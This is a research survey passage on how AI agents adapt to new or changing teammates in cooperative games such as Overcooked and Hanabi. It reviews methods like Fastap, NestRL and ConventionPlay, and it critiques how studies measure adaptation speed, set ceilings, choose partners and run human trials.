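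Fastap first sorts its training teammates into clusters, so that small differences in behaviour don't count as new types. When training produces the k-th team, the prior probability that it belongs to an existing cluster of n teams is n/(k − 1 + α), and the prior probability that it starts a new cluster is α/(k − 1 + α). With nine earlier teams and α = 1, a cluster of six has a prior of 0.6 and a new cluster has a prior of 0.1. Fastap then weights these priors by how well each cluster predicts the new team's actions.

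A recurrent network summarises play so far in a vector zₜ. Besides the usual loss for earning rewards, it trains on

Σ E‖zₜ − z̄ₘ‖² − log det R,

where the sum runs over clusters and z̄ₘ is the running average of the vector for cluster m. The first term pulls the vector towards its cluster's average as early in the episode as possible and holds it there. R is a matrix of similarities between the clusters' averages, and its determinant grows as they move apart, so the second term keeps the clusters distinct. When the teammates change, the vector should jump to another cluster without any separate test for a change. No agent sees the whole team during play, so each one learns to estimate this vector from its own observations.

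The table shows average returns in a foraging game, where agents must reach food together to collect it. ODITS also infers how its teammates behave, ESCP was designed for sudden changes in the environment, and QMIX has no special method for either.

| Method | Steady teammates | Change every 5–8 steps | Change every 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastap | 0.642 | 0.562 | 0.384 |
| Fastap without clusters | 0.594 | 0.400 | 0.246 |
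| ODITS | 0.637 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| ESCP | 0.618 | 0.404 | 0.271 |
| QMIX | 0.569 | 0.306 | 0.222 |

ODITS nearly matched Fastap with steady teammates but lost 45% of its score when they changed every 5 to 8 steps, while Fastap lost 12%. A good score with steady teammates thus doesn't reliably predict how well an agent handles change. Fastap also led when teammates changed every three steps, but that lead is unreliable because its results had a standard deviation of 0.272. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that teammates never changed during training and in another that they did, so it's unclear how much practice with changes contributed to the results.

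### Two learners that keep missing each other

In all these tests, the partner changed for reasons unrelated to the learner, whereas a partner that is also learning changes because of what the learner does.

In one coordination game, two players choose at the same time between two equally good conventions, A and B. They score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, then see each other's choice. With a partner who always makes the same choice, the learner should copy the partner's last choice, which guarantees a match by the second episode. But if both players follow this rule and start with different conventions, they both switch every episode and never match.

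Now suppose that after each miss, each player switches with probability p and otherwise repeats its choice. They match in the next episode if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so a match takes two more episodes on average. The table gives the average number of episodes from a miss to a match.

| Probability of switching | With a fixed partner | With another learner using the same rule |
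|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.6 |

The rule that adapts fastest to a fixed partner never works with a copy of itself, so a team can slow down when both sides adapt quickly. A learner that doesn't know whether its partner is fixed or adapting could switch about 70% of the time, which works fairly well with both.

Roles solve the problem. In the five-lever game, one player stays and the other copies, so they match in the next episode. Strangers have no agreed roles, but roles can emerge if one player is slower to switch than the other. If one copies after a single miss and the other waits for three, the first one moves and they match. If both wait for three misses, they switch together and miss again. Even identical players can match if each decides at random whether to switch.

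Fast adaptation can still help in other games. In *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* (2026), agents tried to align what they meant by certain categories. Those that kept adapting converged earlier than those whose learning settled down, and their meanings ended up closer together. But they were slower to perceive that they agreed, perhaps because they mistook their own instability for disagreement. Meanings can shift gradually, so two agents can settle on one between their own, which is impossible when there are only two conventions to choose from.

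### Partners that remember everything

A partner that adapts slowly can make a good choice look bad. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* shows how a short trial can mislead a learner whose partner uses fictitious play, a standard learning rule that responds to how often the other player has chosen each action since the start. If the learner has played A for n rounds, its partner won't switch to B until the learner has played B for n + 1 rounds. A learner that plays A for five rounds and then tries B for three will conclude that its partner can't play B.

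The paper proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee good results with every adaptive partner, even if the partner always forgives early mistakes. The comparison is with the best single action the learner could have played throughout. The proof constructs a bad partner for each kind of learner:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until it has probably settled. After that, the partner cooperates only with an action the learner is unlikely to have chosen.
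- If the learner never stops trying alternatives, the partner predicts how long it will stick with each one, and starts to cooperate only after that.

Some algorithms may do either, and a combination of the two partners defeats them. With many actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average loss per round can be close to 1/2, however long the game lasts.

These partners are deliberately perverse because they are built around the learner's exact algorithm. The paper therefore suggests assuming that partners adapt for sensible reasons. One way to do this is to arrange partners in levels, where level 0 has a fixed strategy, level 1 adapts to fixed strategies, and level 2 accounts for a level-1 partner adapting to it.

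### Reasoning at the wrong depth

Players have trouble coordinating when both reason to the same depth. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested this with agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think.) In their simplest game, two players choose between two options for 15 rounds and score 5 points whenever their choices differ. This is the two-convention game with one player's labels swapped.

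After a miss, a depth-0 agent responds to its partner's last choice by switching. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays, and a depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. The table shows the results when each agent remembers only the previous round, along with how long pairs took to deliver a soup in Overcooked.

| Depths of the two agents | Score out of 75 | Steps in Overcooked (limit 100) |
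|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

Deeper reasoning didn't help by itself. Pairs succeeded when their depths differed by exactly one.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It predicts the partner's next action with three models, one for each depth, and keeps count of each model's errors. It then chooses one model's prediction to respond to. With partners of fixed depth, the agent scored between 70 and 75.

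When two of these adaptive agents played together and each always used the model with the fewest errors, they scored 0, because their histories were the same and they switched models at the same time. Mu and colleagues also tried Hedge, a rule that picks a model at random and lowers a model's probability each time it makes an error. Two agents using Hedge averaged 68 because randomness kept them from always switching together, as it did in the two-convention game.

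How deeply agents reason about their partners matters less when several actions would work. With three options instead of two, and a setting that made the model's answers more random, mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66, and well-matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. The experiment changed the number of options and the randomness together, so it doesn't separate their effects. In Overcooked, even two agents that always relied on the best model finished in about 51 steps. The researchers also set each agent's reasoning depth, so the results don't show how deeply language models reason about partners when no depth is set.

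### Learning when to lead

Agents trained only with fixed partners learn to follow their partner's lead, which causes a deadlock if both partners follow. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in an Overcooked kitchen where two cooks must settle on one of three recipes. Existing methods succeeded 95% of the time with fixed partners, but 35% to 56% of the time with partners that adapt. PACE had the highest success rate with adaptive partners, 56%.

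NestRL trains agents in the levels described above. Level-0 agents are hand-designed and each makes one recipe. A level-1 agent trains with them and learns to wait, committing to a recipe after its partner in 85.5% of episodes. A level-2 agent trains with level-1 agents, whose policies no longer change, and learns to go first. It commits before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for the existing methods.

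This raised the success rate with new adaptive partners from 63% to 82%. Biswas and colleagues also applied the same training to the other methods, which improved them too. LIAMX, a baseline from the PACE experiments, rose from 35% to 92%. The choice of training partners therefore mattered more than the design of the network. But the new partners were level-1 agents from other training runs, so they had all learned to follow. Two level-2 agents might both try to lead, and their training doesn't prepare them for that.

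Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents, NestRL and PACE. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. If people had just been getting better at the game, both rates should have risen. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent and a person can improve together within a few episodes.

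Leading also helps when some conventions earn higher rewards than others. A pure follower adopts whichever convention its partner starts with, even if the partner could also play a better one. Sriraman and colleagues therefore trained an agent, ConventionPlay, with some partners that can play only one convention and others that can switch between several. In a 20-round matching game, ConventionPlay waited three to six rounds before adopting the worst convention with a partner that could play no other. Most other methods adopted it after one to three rounds.

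| Method | Fixed partners | Adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| Fictitious co-play | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| CoMeDi | 29.0 | 48.1 |

Holding out lowered ConventionPlay's score with fixed partners by less than a point, and with adaptive partners it scored more than twice as high as fictitious co-play. In a manufacturing task, one baseline scored 88 with fixed partners and 9 with adaptive ones, even though all the conventions gave the same reward. Sriraman and colleagues attribute such drops to both agents repeating non-committal actions while they wait for the other to commit.

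Partners can also take turns adapting. Chirra and colleagues describe a program, written by GPT-6 Astra to play OvercookedV2, that learns how long its partner takes to update a signal after a delivery and waits that long before acting on it. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the program can treat the change as a correction. It then revises its interpretation of the signal and can store the unwanted dish instead of delivering it.

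### Exploiting a partner that adapts

An agent that adapts quickly is also easy for its partner to steer, which is dangerous if their interests differ. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

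Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A learner faces a partner that always defects after the learner defects, but cooperates 60% of the time after the learner cooperates. The learner averages 1 point per round if it always defects, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if it always cooperates, and 1.7 if it alternates. It therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives the partner an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. This is extortion, because the learner accepts a much lower score than its partner's to avoid an even lower one.

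Weis and colleagues trained agents that read the history of a 100-round game as context. They found three stages:

1. Agents trained with a wide range of fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent and respond well within a single game.
2. A new agent trained against one of these fast adapters, with the adapter's weights frozen, learned to extort it.
3. When two extorters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating more.

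Agents that split their training between fixed strategies and other learning agents faced the same pressures and learned to cooperate. They learned to defect when the researchers told them who their opponent was or removed the fixed strategies from training. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents having to infer whom they were playing.

Extortion can't occur when the players share one reward, because neither can gain at the other's expense. The route from extortion to cooperation doesn't apply either, because neither player is tempted to defect. Two cooks who want the same soup can still fail by choosing different recipes, and extortion gives them no way to settle on one. Being easy to steer can even help an agent in such tasks if its partner leads it to a good convention, though a stubborn partner could just as easily lead it to a poor one.

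People may also care about things the shared score leaves out, such as effort. If an agent quickly takes over every job its partner neglects, a person who wants to do less can teach it to do nearly all the work.

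## Measuring how fast teamwork improves

The published scores of the methods described so far are not comparable enough to rank them, because the experiments measured different things. For example, the number of episodes the learner had with a new partner ranged from one to ten million. The table shows the main differences. "None" means the researchers compared the learner only with other agents.

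| Study | Task | Source of partners | Budget | What changes in the learner | Measure | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nekoei and colleagues | Hanabi | Agents trained by several methods | Up to ten million games | Weights | Adaptation regret; scores at several points | 25, the highest possible score |
| Zand and colleagues | Hanabi | Seven agents, each left off the learner's list in turn | Up to four earlier games | Choice among known policies | Average score | Partner's score with itself |
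| Ma and colleagues | Overcooked with a hidden half | Hand-written programs | 5 episodes | Context | Success rate | A response designed for each partner |
| *CooT* | Overcooked | Trained agents with hidden preferences | 50 episodes | Context | Average score; best-response proximity | A trained best response |
| Jing and colleagues | OvercookedV2 | Hand-written programs | 100 episodes | Context | Average score; adaptation gain | None |
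| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Overcooked with timed orders | Trained agents with hidden preferences | 1 long episode | Belief over clusters | Total score | None |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | Overcooked in new kitchens | Separately trained copies; imitators of people | 1 episode | Memory within the episode | Average score | None |
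| Tisnikar and colleagues | Simulated home; Overcooked | Programs with limited capabilities | 5 tasks | Belief about capabilities | Share of actions the partner corrects | No corrections |
| Maini and colleagues | Group number game | Mostly copies of one language model | 10 games | Context | Rounds per game and their trend | None, but human groups for comparison |
| Davidson and colleagues | Mazes | Language models | 1 maze | Context | Share of the route completed | The full route |

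### One partner, three learners

Which learner looks best can depend on the measure, even with the same partner and the same budget. Suppose the ceiling is 25 and three learners each play ten episodes. Learner A scores 15 every time. Learner B scores 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 23, 23 and 23. Learner C always scores 24.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in episode 1 | 15 | 5 | 24 |
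| Score in episode 10 | 15 | 23 | 24 |
| Average score | 15 | 16.7 | 24 |
| Average share of the ceiling | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Regret after 5 episodes | 50 | 70 | 5 |
| Regret after 10 episodes | 100 | 83 | 10 |
| Gain from first half to second | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |
| First episode at 90% of the ceiling | Never | 7 | 1 |

Learner A has lower regret for the first seven episodes. In the eighth, B's total passes A's, 121 points to 120, and B stays ahead from then on. A five-episode test and a ten-episode test would therefore rank the two learners in opposite orders.

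A and C have the same gain, although C plays far better. The last measure depends on the threshold. If it is set at 14 points, A reaches it three episodes before B.

All these measures come from the same adaptation curves, so researchers who publish the full curve and the ceiling let readers calculate whichever measure they need. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that average scores can hide how fast agents adapt and how consistently they play.

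A reliable curve takes many repeated runs. With the standard deviation of 1.86 points found in human Hanabi games, a one-point difference between two episodes is twice its standard error only after about 28 runs. Researchers can repeat a program's first meeting with a partner as often as necessary by erasing the program's memory each time.

### Choosing the ceiling

The choice of ceiling doesn't change the order of learners by regret. Best-response proximity divides by the ceiling, however, so a wrong ceiling can reverse a ranking. Suppose two learners play with a flexible partner, whose ceiling is 25, and a stubborn one, whose ceiling is 10:

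| Learner | Score with flexible partner | Score with stubborn partner | Average share, true ceilings | Average share, both ceilings set to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Y | 15 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Y comes out ahead with the true ceilings and X with the game's highest score.

The partner's self-play score is easy to obtain but can be too low as a baseline for regret. In Zand and colleagues' experiment, Holmesbot scored higher with Valuebot than with itself, so a learner that played as well as Valuebot would have negative regret. *RecBayes* tests the original team before replacing one of its members with the learner. A real team has achieved the resulting score, though a better teammate than the one replaced might exist.

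A trained best response is closer to the definition of the ceiling, but training and measurement both introduce errors. The ceilings that *CooT* lists range from 0 to 220. In the four kitchens without multiple recipes, every ceiling is a multiple of 20, the value of one soup. Averages over many varied episodes would rarely all be multiples of 20, so some of these ceilings may have been measured over very few episodes. Errors in the ceiling matter most with weak partners, whose ceilings are low. If a partner's listed ceiling is 40 but its best response really averages 30, a learner that scores 20 appears to have reached half the ceiling when it has reached two thirds.

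*CooT* leaves out partners whose best response scores zero. This can also remove the hardest cases from the test, because a zero may only mean that training failed.

The best-response score, even when known exactly, is too high a ceiling for the first few episodes, because reaching it requires knowing the partner in advance. In the three-block game, the best possible learner still has an average regret of 1 after three episodes. A fairer ceiling for each episode is the best average score a learner could reach without knowing the partner beforehand.

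Nobody can calculate the best possible score in Hanabi or Overcooked for an agent that isn't told who its partner is, but researchers could approximate it by training a separate learner on the test partners without telling it which one it has met. The gap between this learner's score and the best response's would estimate how much score is lost in finding out about the partner. The gap between the tested learner's score and this learner's would show how much the tested learner could still improve.

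### Choosing the partners

A test of adaptation needs partners that call for different responses, not just partners that act differently. Wang and colleagues' toolkit, ZSC-Eval, therefore compares the partners' best responses. As *CooT* applies the method, each best response gets a vector θ that records how often events such as picking up a dish happen in an episode. The similarity of partners i and j is Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and the diversity of a set S is the determinant

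BR-Div(S) = det(K_S).

For two vectors of length 1 with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². It is 0 if the best responses produce the same mix of events, 0.19 if k = 0.9, and 1 if they have no events in common. The method can only detect differences in the events the designer has listed, so two best responses that do the same jobs in a different order look identical.

*CooT* used this method to pick its main test partners in Coordination Ring, then repeated the test with two randomly drawn sets:

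| Agent | Set chosen for diversity | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |

Cloning comes last in all three sets, but the order of the other three methods changes each time. HSP leads in two sets and CooT in the third, where CooT's score varied by about 13 points between training runs. *CooT* nonetheless describes the relative performance as stable. Ten partners are enough here to identify a weak method, but not to rank the better ones.

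How much the test partners differ from the training partners matters just as much, and most studies test only one level of difference. *CooT* draws both groups from the same process, while the main test in ICRL4AHT, Jing and colleagues' benchmark, uses trained agents as training partners and hand-written programs as test partners. Jing and colleagues suggest testing a range, from partners that resemble the training pool to ones far outside it. A learner whose gain shrinks steadily as partners become less familiar would be more useful than one whose gain vanishes with any unfamiliar partner, but testing at a single level can't show which kind a learner is.

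Sriraman and colleagues control more precisely what is new. They write test partners by hand to follow conventions that also appeared in training, then train adaptive partners as best responses to various subsets of these handwritten partners. They therefore know which conventions an adaptive partner had the chance to learn, and if a learner settles for a poor convention, they can check whether a better one was probably available. Because the learner already knows the conventions, the test measures how well it finds out what a partner can do, not how well it learns a new way of playing.

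### Averaging over partners

An average over partners can hide complete failures. Suppose a learner scores 20 with eight partners and 0 with two. Its mean is 16, but its interquartile mean is 20, because that measure drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, including both zeros. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the scores and a 95% confidence interval. Reports should also include the lowest score, so that readers can see when a learner fails with some partners.

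Published error ranges are hard to compare because they describe different kinds of variation. In *CooT*'s main results, the figure after "±" is the standard deviation across three training runs, so a large value means that training is unreliable. In Jing and colleagues' results for each partner family, it is the standard deviation across five partners, so a large value means that some partners are easier than others. When two learners play with the same partners, researchers can avoid much of this problem by calculating the difference between the learners' results for each partner and then averaging those differences.

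Averaging also changes the shape of a curve. In the three-block game, the average rises evenly from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1, but every run jumps from 0 to 1 once the learner finds the right block. A smooth average curve therefore doesn't show that the learner improves gradually with any partner.

### What counts as one episode

A budget of five episodes is hard to interpret without the length of each episode. *CooT*'s episodes last 200 steps, while the single game in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* lasts 2,400. Watching a partner for 1,000 steps therefore takes five episodes in the first study and less than half of one in the second.

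Episode lengths can differ even within one benchmark. In ICRL4AHT, a 500-step context holds five of the shortened episodes in the training recordings, but only one and a quarter full episodes.

Episode lengths can also depend on how well the team plays. In *RecBayes*, an episode ends when the team solves the task, and the score is the number of steps it took. If a poor first attempt takes 300 steps and a good one takes 30, the weaker team's learner gets ten times as much evidence before the second episode. Comparing learners by episode number therefore favours those that start badly. Plotting performance against the total number of steps removes this advantage.

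Counting steps alone isn't enough either, because each new episode gives the team a fresh start. A study therefore needs to report the number of steps, the number of fresh starts, and what the learner remembers after each fresh start.

### Whether preparation counts

The budget covers only play with the new partner. Nekoei and colleagues place no limit on training before the test, which can be extensive. To make the recordings for ICRL4AHT, Jing and colleagues trained an agent for 60 million steps with each of 80 partners in each of six layouts. That is 28.8 billion steps, or 72 million full episodes, before either transformer began to learn.

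*CooT* reports that one training run for one kitchen takes about 19 hours on a single graphics processor, including an hour to collect the recordings. HSP and MEP take about five hours each. These figures exclude the time spent training the original pool of partners.

If preparation takes C episodes and the agent then plays k episodes with each of n partners, the average is C/n + k episodes per partner. ICRL4AHT used about 12 million preparation episodes per layout, which comes to 12,000 per partner with 1,000 partners and 12 per partner with a million. Heavy preparation therefore makes sense for a product with many users, but not for a robot that will work with one family.

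Adding the two kinds of episode together would still be misleading, because preparation uses computer time and the budget uses the partner's time. A person may not mind that an agent practised for a billion steps, but will mind playing a hundred bad games with it. It is more useful to give every method the same training partners and similar computing time, and to report these separately from the budget. Otherwise, a method may seem to adapt faster only because its larger pool of training partners already included one like the test partner.

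### Testing what the learner has learned

A rising curve shows that the team is improving, but the learner may be getting used to the kitchen or the rules rather than to its partner. For a learner that uses context, researchers can separate these effects by changing only what the context contains. The scores below are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Context at the start of episode 6 | Score in episode 6 |
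|---|---|
| Empty | 25 |
| The learner's five episodes with another partner | 32 |
| The learner's five episodes with this partner | 40 |
| A skilled agent's five episodes with this partner | 50 |

The learner's own history with this partner raises the score by 15 points. A history with someone else raises it by seven, so those seven points reflect knowledge of the game or simply the benefit of a full context. The other eight depend on the partner. The score in the last row is ten points higher still, which suggests that the learner can use good evidence but doesn't collect enough of it. If that row had also scored 40, the problem would more likely be in how the learner uses what it sees.

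The swapped history should come from several other partners in turn. A partner with opposite habits could mislead the learner and make its knowledge of the real partner look more valuable than it is, while a partner with similar habits would make that knowledge look less valuable. When given the skilled agent's record, the learner may just copy that agent's actions. Researchers could check for this by hiding those actions and keeping only the partner's.

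The same tests work for other kinds of learner. The equivalent of an empty context is the original set of probabilities for a learner that keeps a belief, and the original weights for one that fine-tunes. With language models, it also helps to measure how well each model does the task alone, as Davidson and colleagues did with their mazes.

Recovery times after a change of partner also need a control. If a single good episode counts as recovery, luck alone could produce *CooT*'s average of 3.67 episodes. An agent that never adapts but has a 27% chance of reaching the target in any episode would take 3.7 episodes on average. Running the test with a non-adaptive agent would help show whether luck explains the result, as would requiring the agent to stay at the target for several episodes.

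### Studies with people

Most of the larger human studies can't show improvement over repeated episodes, because each person met each agent only once.

| Study | People | Consecutive episodes with the same agent | Result over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | 1, lasting four minutes | First meeting only |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | 1, lasting 200 steps | First meeting only |
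| *CooT* | 36 | 8 | One average over all eight |
| Biswas and colleagues | 25 | 5, in each of two rounds | Success rose with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 | 5 | One average over all five |

The two largest studies are good evidence about first meetings. Participants also answered questions about trust or adaptability, but someone who has played one game with an agent can't judge whether it would play the next one differently.

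*CooT* had to modify ZSC-Eval's platform for human studies so that people could play repeatedly with the same agent. Each person played eight episodes with an agent, which took about 5.3 minutes in total, not much more than the four minutes in the largest study. CooT's context holds five episodes, so it was full only for the last three. With programmed partners, the agent took up to 15 episodes to improve, so eight episodes is a short test of its main ability.

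A single average over those eight episodes can't show whether an agent improved or started well. Participants' written comments disagreed on this. One wrote that the pair became "more efficient" after a poor start, while another thought the agent "performs best at the beginning". Thirteen people made negative comments about CooT, compared with 11 for MEP, 19 for cloning and 21 for HSP.

Scores for each episode would help, but people learn as well. A better study would divide participants at random into two groups that play with the same agent. In one group, the agent keeps its memory between episodes, and in the other it secretly loses it. A third group would practise with different partners and meet the agent only in the last episode. Suppose first meetings average 40 points and the groups' final scores are as follows:

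| Group | Score in the final episode |
|---|---|
| Same agent throughout, memory kept | 60 |
| Same agent throughout, memory cleared each time | 52 |
| Practice with other partners, then a first game with this agent | 47 |

The agent's memory would then account for eight of the 20 points gained, people's practice at the game for seven, and their familiarity with this agent for five. This division is approximate, because people may behave differently with an agent that remembers them. But it estimates how much each source contributed to the improvement, which a rating for adaptivity does not.

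Such a study needs many participants because each person can meet a given agent for the first time only once. Programs that imitate people avoid this problem. Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi bots partly because earlier researchers had kept their human data and imitation programs private, so nobody else could repeat the tests. Their bots are cheap, are the same for every researcher, and can repeat a first encounter with a learner thousands of times.

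However, the bots learned from the pooled games of many players, so each probably blends their habits. Few-shot coordination is meant to test how well an agent learns the habits of an individual partner, and these bots may give it little to learn. The challenge also scores an agent by its average over 1,000 games, which hides any improvement in the first ten.

A set of imitators, each copying one person, would suit the problem better. Researchers could train on some players, test on others, and report the score for each game. Records of two strangers playing together repeatedly would add a human standard by showing how many games people need to learn each other's habits.
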